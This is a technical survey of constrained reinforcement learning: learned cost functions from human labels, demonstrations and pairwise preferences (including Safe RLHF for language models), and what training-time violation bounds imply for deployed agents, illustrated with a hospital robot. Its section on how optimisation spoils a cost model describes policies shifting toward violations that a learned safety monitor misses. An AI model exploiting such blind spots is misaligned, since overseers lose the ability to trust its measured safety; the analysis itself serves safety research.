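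The paper reports "zero constraint violations throughout training" on the speed-limit tasks, meaning that the average cost stayed below 25. An agent with an average cost of 20 still breaks the speed limit regularly. It is also unclear how often an agent can break it under a limit of 25. Gao and colleagues describe the plotted cost as discounted, and at their γ of 0.99, a discounted limit of 25 can permit ten times as many violating steps as an undiscounted one.

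Two further experiments help test whether underestimation causes the excess. In one, the researchers replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed amount of 3, 5 or 15, which raises the critic's estimates everywhere. The agents performed worse, and they exceeded the limit more often with 5 than with 3. In the other, the researchers trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate. This only partly reduced the underestimation, and the agents kept to the limit less well than with MICE. Correcting the bias seems to help, but the first experiment shows that raising the estimates is not enough, and some of the benefit probably comes from showing the agent where the danger is.

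MICE has a worst-case bound of its own:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d − I + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected total of the added intrinsic cost. Gao and colleagues present this as tighter than the bound for constrained policy optimization, and it is whenever I is positive. But they also use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, so the last term is again 1,400 times ε_C. To make the critic converge to the true cost, they shrink β towards zero as training continues. I shrinks with it, and the bound gradually returns to the one from 2017. The improvement in their experiments is real, but the bound accounts for very little of it.

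All of these results depend on a correct cost signal. The simulators report each collision, fall or instance of speeding without error, but Gao and colleagues warn that real costs may be noisy and inaccurately reflect how dangerous a state is. They suggest storing a state only when its expected cost over many later steps is high, so that one faulty reading matters less. That would reduce the effect of random errors, but it wouldn't correct a cost function that is consistently wrong about what counts as a violation.

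## When the cost function is itself learned

In the experiments so far, a simulator recorded every violation. A hospital has no such record for much of what it wants to forbid. A contact sensor can register a collision, but no sensor registers that the robot cut in front of a frail patient or blocked a doorway in an emergency. People recognise such behaviour even if they couldn't define it completely in advance, so developers can fit a learned cost function, ĉ(s, a), to people's judgements or behaviour.

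A learned cost function determines what counts as a violation, and a safety critic predicts future violations using training targets from that function. Even a critic that predicts the learned cost perfectly can therefore miss real violations. If ĉ is zero whenever the robot blocks a doorway, the critic will predict no risk from blocking doorways, however much data it has. Any bound on violations during training then applies to the learned cost, which may differ from what the hospital cares about.

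People can provide the necessary information by approving or rejecting whole runs, by demonstrating the task, or by comparing pairs of runs.

### Approving or rejecting whole runs

The simplest label is one verdict per run. For example, a nurse watches the agent make a delivery and says whether it was acceptable. But constrained training needs a cost for each step, so the learning method has to infer which steps caused a rejection.

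The method of Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, gives each step a score p between 0 and 1. The estimated probability that the whole run is safe is the product of the scores:

P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T.

A step with a score of 1 leaves the run's probability of being safe unchanged, and a step with a score of 0.4 cuts it by 60%. If a four-step run has scores of 1, 0.99, 0.4 and 1, its probability of being safe is about 0.40, and almost all of the drop comes from the third step. No score can exceed 1, so good behaviour later in a run can't make up for an earlier violation.

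With y = 1 for an approved run and y = 0 for a rejected one, the network learns its scores by minimising

−E[y·log P(safe) + (1 − y)·log(1 − P(safe))].

The network has to lower at least one step's score to fit a rejected run, but it also has to keep the scores of steps in approved runs close to 1. It therefore tends to give low scores to steps that occur mainly in rejected runs.

Low and Kumar want at least 90% of the policy's runs to be safe. They turn this into a limit on a sum, which standard constrained training can handle:

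E[log p₀ + log p₁ + …] ≥ log 0.9.

The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that satisfies this condition also meets the 90% target, according to the model's own estimates. In effect, each step has a cost of −log p, and the cost limit is 0.105. But the method also discounts the sum, which invalidates the argument because violations late in a run then count for very little.

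They tested the method, TraCeS, on simulated control tasks in which each step had a true cost of 0 or 1 and a run was safe if its total cost was at most 25. A script applied this rule in place of human reviewers, so the labels contained no human error. They first trained the safety model on recorded runs to about 95% accuracy, then kept retraining it on newly labelled runs as the policy changed. On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks for constrained agents, the final policies had mean true costs of 11.3 to 24.1. Training each task took about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs. A Lagrangian method with access to the true costs had a mean true cost above 25 on three of the eight tasks.

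A simpler model, which estimated a cost for each step and a budget for the run, did much worse on some tasks, and its policies had a mean cost of 284 on one of them. Low and Kumar point out that adding the same constant to the budget and to the total cost leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine either number.

The TraCeS results are mean costs, so they don't show whether the policies met the 90% target. Counting the steps with a high learned cost also wouldn't give the number of unsafe steps, because the learned cost was usually highest just after the running total of unsafe steps reached 25, with smaller spikes at other unsafe steps. This is a sensible way to fit the labels, since a run goes from approved to rejected at that point. If nurses tolerate two near misses and reject a delivery at the third, the model may likewise learn to flag mainly the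 third.

### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from demonstrations, so nobody has to label anything. Experts carry out the task while obeying the constraint, and the learner infers it from what they avoid. For example, if a route through a ward would save time but the experts always go around, there is presumably a rule against it. The method usually assumes that the learner knows the reward.

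The algorithm alternates between proposing a constraint and training a policy. After k policies, it looks for the constraint C that catches as many of their runs as possible without catching any expert run:

maximise E₁[C] + … + E_k[C] subject to E_expert[C] = 0.

C is 1 for a run that breaks the proposed constraint and 0 otherwise, and each E is an average over one policy's runs. The algorithm then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the constraint. If the constraint is too loose, the new policy will earn reward through behavior that the constraint should forbid, and its runs become evidence for a stricter constraint in the next round.

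*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses this procedure to learn rules about the order of events. One rule requires a simulated agent to stay away from red regions, and to avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. The algorithm builds candidate rules from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It then keeps the best candidates and alters them or swaps parts between them to make new ones.

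The agent learned this navigation rule from 20 demonstrations. In another task, a simulated gripper learned from 100 demonstrations to push a peg into a shallow hole while maintaining contact. The hole in these demonstrations was tilted by up to 10°. The researchers knew the true rules, so they could measure true violation rates. They counted an episode as a violation if it broke the true rule at any step.

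ILCL's violation rate was as high as 32.5% in the navigation environments used for learning. It was 63.3% when the researchers transferred the rule learned for the peg task to holes tilted by 45° or 90° and trained new policies there. Other methods were worse. Their rates in the unseen environments were above 85.9% in all but one case, where the agent often got stuck at the start.

Such violations can happen because the learned rule is wrong or because the policy doesn't follow it. To isolate errors in the rule, Cho and colleagues evaluated 1,000 runs that satisfied the learned rule. For the four example rules they list, 1.3%, 18.5%, 0% and 11.2% of those runs broke the true rule, an average of 7.8%. A detector that used the learned rules would have reported no violations in these runs.

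The 11.2% is for the peg task. It is so far below 63.3% that most violations in the tilted holes probably came from policies that also broke the learned rule. Cho and colleagues partly blame Lagrangian training, which allows a policy to trade violations for reward. They also note that the typical violation in this task was small.

This procedure needs policies that break the true rule, because their runs show what the current constraint fails to forbid. Running them is fine in a simulator but dangerous on a physical robot. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this danger by predicting forbidden behaviour instead of running it. They learn a model of the robot's dynamics from the safe demonstrations, then use it to predict what would have happened if the expert had acted slightly differently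 over a short stretch. If the changed actions would have earned more reward, the expert presumably avoided them because they were forbidden. The researchers prove that such a sequence must contain a violation if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact.

In tests in four simulated mazes, a planner used the learned constraint to find a route. The agent was in violation on 4.2% to 9.3% of steps, compared with 14.0% to 20.9% for an earlier method that also learned from unsafe recordings. Even with the true constraint, the planner was in violation on up to 6.0% of steps because it sometimes clipped corners. The method requires a known reward, and its predictions may be poor far from the demonstrations.

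Experts can also avoid things for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a learned constraint to label simulated runs, then train a filter on those runs to correct unsafe actions. They warn that the constraint will be too strict if the expert departs from the standard controller when there is no danger. For example, a robot trained on demonstrations by hospital porters who always keep to the right out of habit may learn that the left side of the corridor is forbidden.

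### Failure and the point of no return

Even ideal demonstrations may not reveal the constraint that the expert had in mind. Suppose the hospital robot is heading for a wall and is already too close to stop or turn away. The failure set contains only the states in which a failure has already happened. The backward reachable tube also contains states like this one, from which nothing the robot does can guarantee that it avoids failure if outside disturbances, such as slippery floors, are as bad as possible.

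*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning a constraint from safe demonstrations recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. An expert who reliably avoids failure must stay out of the tube, and anyone who stays out of the tube avoids failure, because the tube contains the failure set. The best policies are therefore the same whether the constraint is the tube or the failure set, so we can't tell from safe demonstrations, however many there are, which one the expert was using.

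To see why the learner ends up with the tube, consider a learner that compares the states visited by an unconstrained policy with those visited by the expert. The best way to tell them apart is the score

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_policy(s)/ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ measures how often each of them visits state s. The score is infinite wherever the unconstrained policy goes and the expert never does. If the unconstrained policy visits every state and the expert visits every safe state, the states with an infinite score are exactly those in the tube.

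The proof assumes a perfect learning algorithm and enough randomness in both policies to give this coverage. Real demonstrations have gaps, so a safe state that no expert happened to visit would also look forbidden. Demonstrations of many different tasks help fill these gaps.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. A disturbance could push either car at a speed of up to about 0.85. The agile car could reverse at 0.9, but the other could manage only 0.1, so it had to keep much further from the obstacle. The researchers computed each car's true tube numerically, then learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations per car. Each learned constraint resembled that car's tube. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier research commonly used agile systems, which may be why the difference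 between tube and obstacle was easy to miss.

A learned constraint depends on the robot that provided the demonstrations, so it can give the wrong violation rate for a different robot. Suppose the hospital learns a constraint from a heavy robot that needs two metres to stop, then buys a light one that needs only one. If the light robot is 1.5 metres from a wall and approaching it at full speed, it violates the learned constraint even though it can still stop in time, so the reported rate will be too high. Training the light robot with this constraint will also make it unnecessarily cautious, as Qadri and colleagues show for transfers to more agile systems.

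A constraint learned from the light robot would still register every collision by the heavy one, but not the moment when a collision became inevitable, so it would make a poor alarm. It could still be useful for training. If the light robot is agile enough for its tube to match the failure set, the heavy robot can learn under this constraint to brake early enough without becoming too cautious.

### Comparing pairs

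People often find it easier to say which of two things is worse than to put a number on either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separately collected comparisons of harmlessness.

The cost model assigns a number C to each answer. It predicts that people will judge answer A less harmful than answer B with probability

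σ(C(B) − C(A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If B's cost is 2 higher than A's, this probability is 88%. People also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The model treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary answer with zero cost, so the predicted probability that an answer is safe is σ(−C). Training minimises the average of −log(predicted probability) over all the labels, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily.

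The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier. Another penalty keeps the model close to its original version (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). Dai and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds and, from the second, added prompts from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers.

Because safe answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is unsafe. Developers can't rely on the size of the costs to fix this, because comparisons mainly show the order of the answers. Suppose four robot runs have true costs of 0, 10, 30 and 200, and the limit is 25. A cost model could score them −2, −1, 1 and 2, which ranks all four correctly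 and puts the two unsafe runs above zero. The average score would be 0, which is within the learned limit, but the true average is 60, which is above the limit of 25.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that this problem is common because accidents tend to lead to more accidents and a few runs have very high costs. They adapted the Safe RLHF cost model to simulated robots and compared it with their own method, PbCRL. The table lists the mean true cost of the final policies in three navigation tasks.

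| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Safe RLHF cost model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The policies trained with the Safe RLHF cost model exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues think the steady costs at the end of training indicate that these policies satisfied the learned constraint. If so, a developer who checked only the learned cost would have missed the violation.

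PbCRL changes the predicted probability that a run is unsafe to σ(C − δ), so the model has to give unsafe runs higher costs to predict the same probability. This stretches out the upper end of the cost distribution. In the paper's tests, δ = 1 worked best, while δ = 2 made the robots too cautious. The method still assumes that people's judgements contain no mistakes or inconsistencies.

In a small language-model experiment, Li and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF and PbCRL had almost the same average learned cost, −2.97 and −3.03. But when another language model judged the answers for harmlessness, their win rates were 76.5% and 82.1%. Methods with similar average costs can therefore produce noticeably different behaviour, at least as judged by another model.

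*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) observes that demonstration methods and Safe RLHF both need someone to separate the task from the constraint beforehand. Demonstration methods separate them by assuming a known reward, and Safe RLHF by collecting two kinds of comparison. Neither Safe RLHF's cost limit nor its training procedure provides a formal guarantee about the finished model, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test on held-out data.

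### How optimisation spoils a cost model

A cost model can be accurate at the start of training and unreliable by the end, even if the model itself does not change. Training reduces the violations that the model detects but does not directly penalise the ones it misses, so the missed violations become a larger share of those that remain.

Suppose the hospital robot initially violates its constraint in 10% of runs and the cost model detects 95% of those violations. In 10,000 runs, it flags 950 violations and misses 50. Perhaps it detects when the robot bumps into someone in front of it, but not when the robot clips someone's heel while reversing. Training then cuts the flagged violations to 10 but leaves the number of missed violations at 50.

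| In 10,000 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged violations | 950 | 10 |
| Missed violations | 50 | 50 |
| Reported rate | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| True rate | 10% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Training has cut the robot's true violation rate from 10% to 0.6%, but the reported rate is now only a sixth of the true rate. The cost model's sensitivity, the share of real violations it flags, has fallen from 95% to about 17% (10 of 60). The model still classifies 9,950 of the 10,000 runs correctly, so its accuracy hasn't changed. Accuracy, such as the initial TraCeS model's 95%, is therefore weak evidence of how many violations a model will catch later.

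Dividing the reported rate of 0.1% by the original sensitivity of 0.95 raises it only to 0.105%, which is still almost six times too low. For sensitivity to be 95% after training, with the same 10 flagged violations, the model could miss only about one violation in 20,000 runs. This would require an initial sensitivity of about 99.95%.

The example assumes that the model never flags an acceptable run. If it did, some or all of the final 0.1% could be false alarms, and the sensitivity would be lower than 17%. The example also assumes that nobody updates the model during training and that the rate of missed violations stays the same.

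That last assumption could be too pessimistic, because learning to slow down near people might prevent both kinds of collision. If the missed violations fell in the same proportion as the flagged ones, the sensitivity would stay at 95% and the true rate would be about 0.105%.

The assumption could also be too optimistic, because the robot may replace violations that the model penalises with violations that it doesn't. Suppose the robot starts reversing through crowds, and a fifth of the 950 flagged violations become missed ones as a result. There would then be 240 missed violations and 10 flagged ones. The reported rate would still be 0.1%, but the true rate would be 2.5% and the sensitivity 4%.

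For the same reason, a fall in learned cost is weak evidence of a fall in violations. *BeaverTails* (2023) uses a fixed cost model to score a language model's answers before and after Safe RLHF. The costs fell, so the training achieved its immediate aim. But checking whether the cost model also missed more of the remaining harmful answers requires a separate source of labels.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and pessimistic costs

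The most direct remedy is to have people label runs from the new policy and retrain the cost model on them. Li and colleagues compared their full method, which does this, with a version that learned its cost model only from older recordings. The full method lowered the mean true cost from 22.70 to 18.50 in the Goal task (limit 20) and from 37.48 to 34.86 in the Push task (limit 35). It also adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the share that people label unsafe, and this adjustment may account for some of the improvement.

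Fresh labels become less informative as violations become rarer. In the hospital example, the true rate after training is 0.6%, so a random batch of 100 runs has a 55% chance of containing no violations. About one in 200 unflagged runs contains a missed violation. Reviewers would need to check about 600 unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 10,000 to find 50 for retraining.

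Reviewing only the runs where the model is uncertain saves effort. Low and Kumar use uncertainty to choose which runs to label, and their policies did about as well as when they labelled every run. But this approach may miss violations that the model confidently classifies as safe. Extra labels also won't help if the reviewers can't see a violation, for instance because the camera points the wrong way. Training the policy further against the updated model can lower the model's sensitivity again, so labelling has to continue for as long as the policy keeps changing.

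An ensemble is a group of cost models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. The developers can flag a run if any of the models flags it, or use the highest of their cost estimates. If five models each missed 5% of violations independently, all five would miss only about three in ten million violations. In practice, models that learn from the same labels and sensors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed violations happen where no camera can see them. Even if the ensemble caught the other 10 and training then eliminated them, 40 missed violations would remain alongside 10 other flagged ones, a sensitivity of only 20%.

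A pessimistic cost function deliberately overestimates costs. Developers can raise the cost of doubtful or unfamiliar behaviour, lower the threshold for flagging a run, or set a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried stricter limits with the Safe RLHF cost model in the Goal task. This reduced the true cost but balanced reward and safety less well than PbCRL did. They point out that developers who learn a constraint from preferences may not know the true limit, so they can't tell how much stricter to be.

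Too much pessimism can make an agent useless. In the Button task, another method that Li and colleagues tested had a mean cost of 4.26, far below the limit of 40, probably because its cost function overestimated the danger. Its average reward was −2.01, compared with 8.96 for the policy trained on the true costs. Pessimism also does little about violations that the model scores as ordinary. If lowering the threshold cut the missed violations in the hospital example by half, to 25, the sensitivity after training would still be only 10/35, or 29%.

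## What a training bound says about the deployed agent

A bound on violations in training does not by itself give a violation rate for the deployed agent, even if the cost function is perfectly correct. Most such bounds limit the total violations over thousands of successive policies, but the hospital will run only one, usually the last. It will also run that policy under its own conditions, perhaps without the randomness or the filter used in training.

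In this theory, a policy's violation is the amount by which its expected cost per episode exceeds the limit d, so a policy with zero violation can still have accidents.

### What a total leaves open

In the usual episodic setting, the agent picks a policy, runs it for one episode, learns from the result and picks the next. The theorem bounds the total excess over K episodes. For many algorithms this bound grows as √K, so running four times as many episodes only doubles it, and the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

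Suppose the hospital robot trains for K = 10,000 episodes and the bound on its total excess is 100. The average excess is then at most 0.01 per episode, but the final policy's excess can be much larger. For example, the bound allows 9,900 episodes exactly at the limit followed by 100 that each exceed it by 1. A frozen copy of the last policy would then exceed the limit by 1 for as long as the hospital used it. If the whole excess of 100 fell in the final episode, the hospital would receive a policy with an expected cost of 125, when the limit is 25.

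Longer training doesn't remove this possibility. After a million episodes, the same bound would be 1,000. The total cost of a 1,000-step episode can't exceed that anyway, so the bound would no longer rule out any amount of excess cost in the last policy.

A bound of 100 is also optimistic, because "grows as √K" leaves out the factors that multiply √K. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, list several earlier algorithms whose bounds are of the order of

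H²·√(S³·A·K),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, ran their experiments on tiny problems with S = 20, A = 5 and H = 5. For 10,000 episodes of such a problem, the expression comes to 500,000. Yet if every step had the maximum cost of 1, the total cost would be only 50,000. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bound excludes nothing until the agent has run more than a million episodes. The real excess is usually far smaller than such worst-case figures, but in that case the evidence for it comes from measurement and not from the theorem.

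### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

Many of these bounds apply to a signed total:

(J_C(π₁) − d) + (J_C(π₂) − d) + … + (J_C(π_K) − d).

A policy well within its limit contributes a negative number, which cancels the excess of another policy. If the robot's policies alternate between expected costs of 5 and 45, with a limit of 25, the signed total after 10,000 episodes is zero. Half the policies were nevertheless 20 over the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have a perfect score in this sense while being unsafe every second episode. They call such totals weak. A strong total replaces each negative term with zero:

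max(0, J_C(π₁) − d) + … + max(0, J_C(π_K) − d).

For the alternating robot, the strong total is 100,000.

This is a realistic worry because Lagrangian training can oscillate. Müller and colleagues ran an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm on a small random problem in which the reward conflicted with the constraint. It kept exceeding the limit for as long as they ran it, although its average error shrank. Larger updates made the oscillations faster but no smaller. They damped the oscillations by adding a bonus for random behaviour to the policy's objective and using a second term to keep the Lagrange multiplier small. The ordinary algorithm still did better on the weak total, so a comparison based on that measure would have favoured the less safe method.

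A bound on the strong total caps how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount. If the total is at most 100, at most 100 episodes can exceed the limit by 1 or more, and at most 1,000 by 0.1 or more. The bound doesn't determine when those episodes occur.

Strong bounds are harder to prove, especially for Lagrangian methods. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) credits work from 2020 with the first strong bounds that grow as √K. Müller and colleagues proved the first strong bound for a Lagrangian algorithm that adjusts the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, and it grows as K^0.93. At that rate, halving the average excess takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. Their algorithm did better in simulations, but they chose its settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have needed many episodes to show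 any benefit.

Sometimes the agent must also learn the limit, as when developers infer a constraint from people's preferences. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that estimate the limit from noisy samples as they go. They prove a bound that grows as √K, but it applies to the signed total, so it too allows alternating policies.

### Deploying a policy drawn at random

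The signed total does give a guarantee under an unusual form of deployment, in which the developers store all K training policies and the agent draws one at random before each episode. The expected cost of this mixture policy is the average of the stored policies' expected costs. If the signed total is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes, the mixture's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.01.

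The hospital might not want such an agent, because the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of a policy. With the alternating policies, every delivery would have a 50% chance of using a policy that is 20 over the limit. Storing thousands of networks also takes a lot of memory, as *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes.

A developer could draw one policy at random from the training run and deploy only that one. This is risky under the signed bound, since *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint significantly. A strong bound makes it much safer. If the strong total is at most 100, no more than 1% of the 10,000 policies can be over the limit by 1 or more, so a policy drawn at random has at most a 1% chance of being that far over. Developers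 rarely deploy a random policy, however, because the early ones are bad at the task. The 1% figure does not apply to the last policy, because it is not chosen at random.

### Keeping every episode within the limit

If every policy in training stays within the cost limit, the last one does too. Liu and colleagues consider an agent that starts with a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the limit. They prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, no policy the agent runs in any of the K episodes has an expected cost above the limit.

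The algorithm keeps separate statistics for every state, action and step of the episode. For each combination, it averages the costs observed so far and adds a safety margin:

pessimistic cost = average observed cost + (1 + H·S)·√(Z/N).

N is the number of times the agent has been in that situation, and Z is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with K and the desired confidence. At first the margins are so large that the agent runs only its safe policy. Once the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and the limit, the agent may try others. Among policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. Unfamiliar actions get high reward estimates, which lead the agent to explore, but their high cost estimates keep it from exploring dangerously.

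On a problem as small as those of Zuo and colleagues, with K = 10,000 and 95% confidence, Z is about 24. Even in a situation the agent has met in every episode, the margin is then 101 × √(24/10,000), or nearly 5 per step, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. The agent would therefore follow its starting policy for all 10,000 episodes, and the zero-violation guarantee would hold only because the agent never tried anything new. The agent would need more than 250,000 episodes to leave that policy.

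A hospital that wants accidents to be rare might set a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per episode, but it would then need to start with a policy already known to be below that limit. The bound on lost reward is proportional to 1/(d − c⁰), where d is the limit and c⁰ is the starting policy's expected cost, so c⁰ = 0.005 gives a factor of 200. The proof also assumes that errors in the observed cost average to zero, which is false if a learned cost function never counts the agent clipping someone's heels while reversing.

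Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm for cases in which a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown. It requires only a cost c⁰ that some policy achieves. The algorithm subtracts a margin from the limit d and shrinks the margin as learning proceeds. Its total excess stays below a fixed bound, however many episodes follow. But episodes under the limit offset those over it in this total, and the agent does exceed the limit in early episodes. The bound is also large. It depends on H⁴S³A/(d − c⁰)², which is 25 million for the same small problem when d is 1 above c⁰.

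### Guarantees for the last policy

Other researchers try to prove guarantees about the final policy directly. Tran, Huynh and Le (2026) motivate this approach in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* by pointing out that a safety-critical application runs a single policy, so that policy should satisfy the constraint.

The strongest result here is probably that of Zuo and colleagues. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines damping terms like those of Müller and colleagues with a shrinking margin. In episode t, the policy has to satisfy

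J_C(π) ≤ d − ε_t,

where ε_t shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6). The margin has to shrink slowly because strong totals don't allow later caution to make up for earlier excess. At each stage it must be at least as large as the errors that remain in the policy and the estimates, apart from an early period whose total excess is limited. The strong total then stays nearly constant, growing at most logarithmically with the number of episodes.

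A second theorem shows that, after enough episodes, the last policy has exactly zero excess and a reward within about ε of the best possible. The number of episodes required grows as ε⁻⁴·log(1/ε), which is about 460 million for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. Reducing the margin tenfold also multiplies the number of episodes by a million.

In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. FlexDOME kept its excess near zero over five runs, while an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm and an earlier improved one oscillated. This is good evidence for the design, but the theorem requires the full margin, so its guarantee doesn't cover the policies from these runs.

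These proofs also assume a finite list of states, with separate statistics for each. Tran and colleagues extended last-policy guarantees to much larger problems that have a suitable mathematical structure, and tested their method on a synthetic problem. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* notes that extensions to general kinds of policy often need overly restrictive assumptions. A neural network that steers a robot from camera images is unlikely to meet those assumptions.

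### Charging for each unsafe step

All the totals so far add up expected costs, so they don't count what happened. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, instead charge the agent for each unsafe state it actually enters. Every state s has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and the state is unsafe if this cost is above a threshold τ. The total charge is the sum of

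max(0, c(s) − τ)

over every step of every episode. If the threshold is 0.5 and the robot enters a state with a cost of 0.9, the charge is 0.4, and no number of safe steps can reduce it.

The charge measures severity as well as frequency, so converting it to a count requires knowing the smallest charge that an unsafe state can incur. If that is 0.1, a total charge of 100 allows up to 1,000 unsafe steps. If some unsafe states are barely over the threshold, the total gives no useful limit on the number of unsafe steps.

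The algorithm at first treats every state as safe. It learns from experience which states are unsafe, then works backwards to find states from which every available action might lead to one. Like a safety critic, it can't learn this without some violations. With T as the total number of steps, its bound is of the order of

√(S·T) + S²·A·H².

The first term stops growing with T if all unsafe states are clearly above the threshold. Xiong and colleagues prove that without that separation, any algorithm will show growth of order √(S·T) on at least one problem. For 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, the second term is 50,000, equal to the number of steps in 10,000 episodes. After a million episodes, the whole bound is 60,000, or 1.2% of the 5 million steps. This percentage is in the units of a violation rate, but it describes the whole training run and leaves out constants and logarithms.

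The theorem also assumes that some policy has no chance of reaching an unsafe state, which is probably false for the hospital robot if any contact counts as unsafe.

### From the training agent to the deployed one

Suppose the hospital somehow knows that the last policy of training was within its limit. The agent it deploys may still behave differently.

Agents in training usually choose their actions partly at random, to explore. Developers often remove this randomness at deployment by having the agent always take its most probable action. This can make the agent safer, for instance if random swerves were causing collisions. But the best policy for a constrained problem may need to be random. Suppose the robot takes a crowded shortcut on 60% of trips, at an expected cost of 38, and a detour on the other 40%, at a cost of 5. Its average cost is 24.8, just within the limit of 25. If it always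 takes the more probable route, its average cost rises to 38.

An action filter raises a similar problem. In Conservative Safety Critics, the training failure rate is that of the policy and the filter combined. Suppose the policy alone would cause a collision in 2% of episodes, and the filter prevents nine out of ten of those collisions. The training rate is then 0.2%. If the hospital removes the filter to make the robot react faster, the rate rises to 2%. Even a useful per-update bound on the filtered agent wouldn't apply to the unfiltered one.

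The theorems also assume that the probabilities of each next state stay the same after deployment. But the hospital may change the mix of wards, buy heavier carts or run the robot for a whole shift without a reset. Changing the mix of wards alone can change the violation rate severalfold, as in the example of the quiet and busy wards. Bounds for runs without resets need a different theory.

### Permitting violations in training

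Developers sometimes deliberately allow a higher violation rate in training than in deployment. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) describes a setting with one cost limit for training and a stricter one for deployment. In a simulator, the training limit can be infinite.

The researchers relaxed the limit because strict constraints can stop an agent from discovering good behaviour. In one of their toy problems, an agent must cross a river five tiles wide to reach its goal, and it may enter at most five river tiles. Two standard algorithms trained under this limit learned to stay at the start. When the researchers began with a looser limit and gradually tightened it, both algorithms learned to cross.

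The simplest schedule lowers the limit in a straight line. After a fraction p of training, it is

p·d_deployment + (1 − p)·d_training.

If the hospital lowered the limit from 125 to 25 over 10,000 episodes, the average limit would be about 75. An agent that followed the schedule exactly would violate its constraint on 7.5% of all training steps and on 2.5% of steps at the end of training, so the training average would be three times the finished policy's violation rate.

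It could also be too low. In a second river problem, the agent may enter only one tile and has to walk around the water. Both algorithms learned to walk around it when they trained under the strict limit from the start. When the limit tightened on a fixed schedule instead, they still crossed the river after training. They stopped crossing when the schedule waited for the agent to meet each limit before tightening it, and added random noise if the agent got stuck.

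Shperberg and colleagues then trained a simulated car on three Safety Gym tasks for 10 million steps, with the deployment limit in force for the last 500,000. The adaptive schedule raised the final reward by 40% to 900% for a Lagrangian algorithm and by 15% to 80% for constrained policy optimization. The Lagrangian policies met the deployment limit, but those from constrained policy optimization exceeded it with or without a schedule. Both phases used the same simulator, so the experiment tests whether agents tighten their behaviour in time, but not whether they cope with new conditions.

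The table compares these approaches. To apply any of them to a deployed agent, the hospital also needs evidence that the costs are right on average, that conditions match those in training, and that the agent still uses the same filter and randomness.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Main assumption | Further evidence needed for a deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed total growing as √K (Zuo and He) | Sum of excesses, minus the slack in safe episodes | A strictly safe policy exists | Tests of the final policy |
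| Mixture of training policies | Expected cost, averaged over the draw | A new random draw for each episode | Event counts for the mixture, or tests of the one policy kept |
| Strong total (Müller and colleagues) | Sum of excesses only | A strictly safe policy exists | Tests of the final policy, which may be one of the bad ones |
| Zero excess in every episode (Liu and colleagues) | Expected cost of every policy run, with high probability | The agent starts with a strictly safe policy | A count of events, since the limit applies to expected cost |
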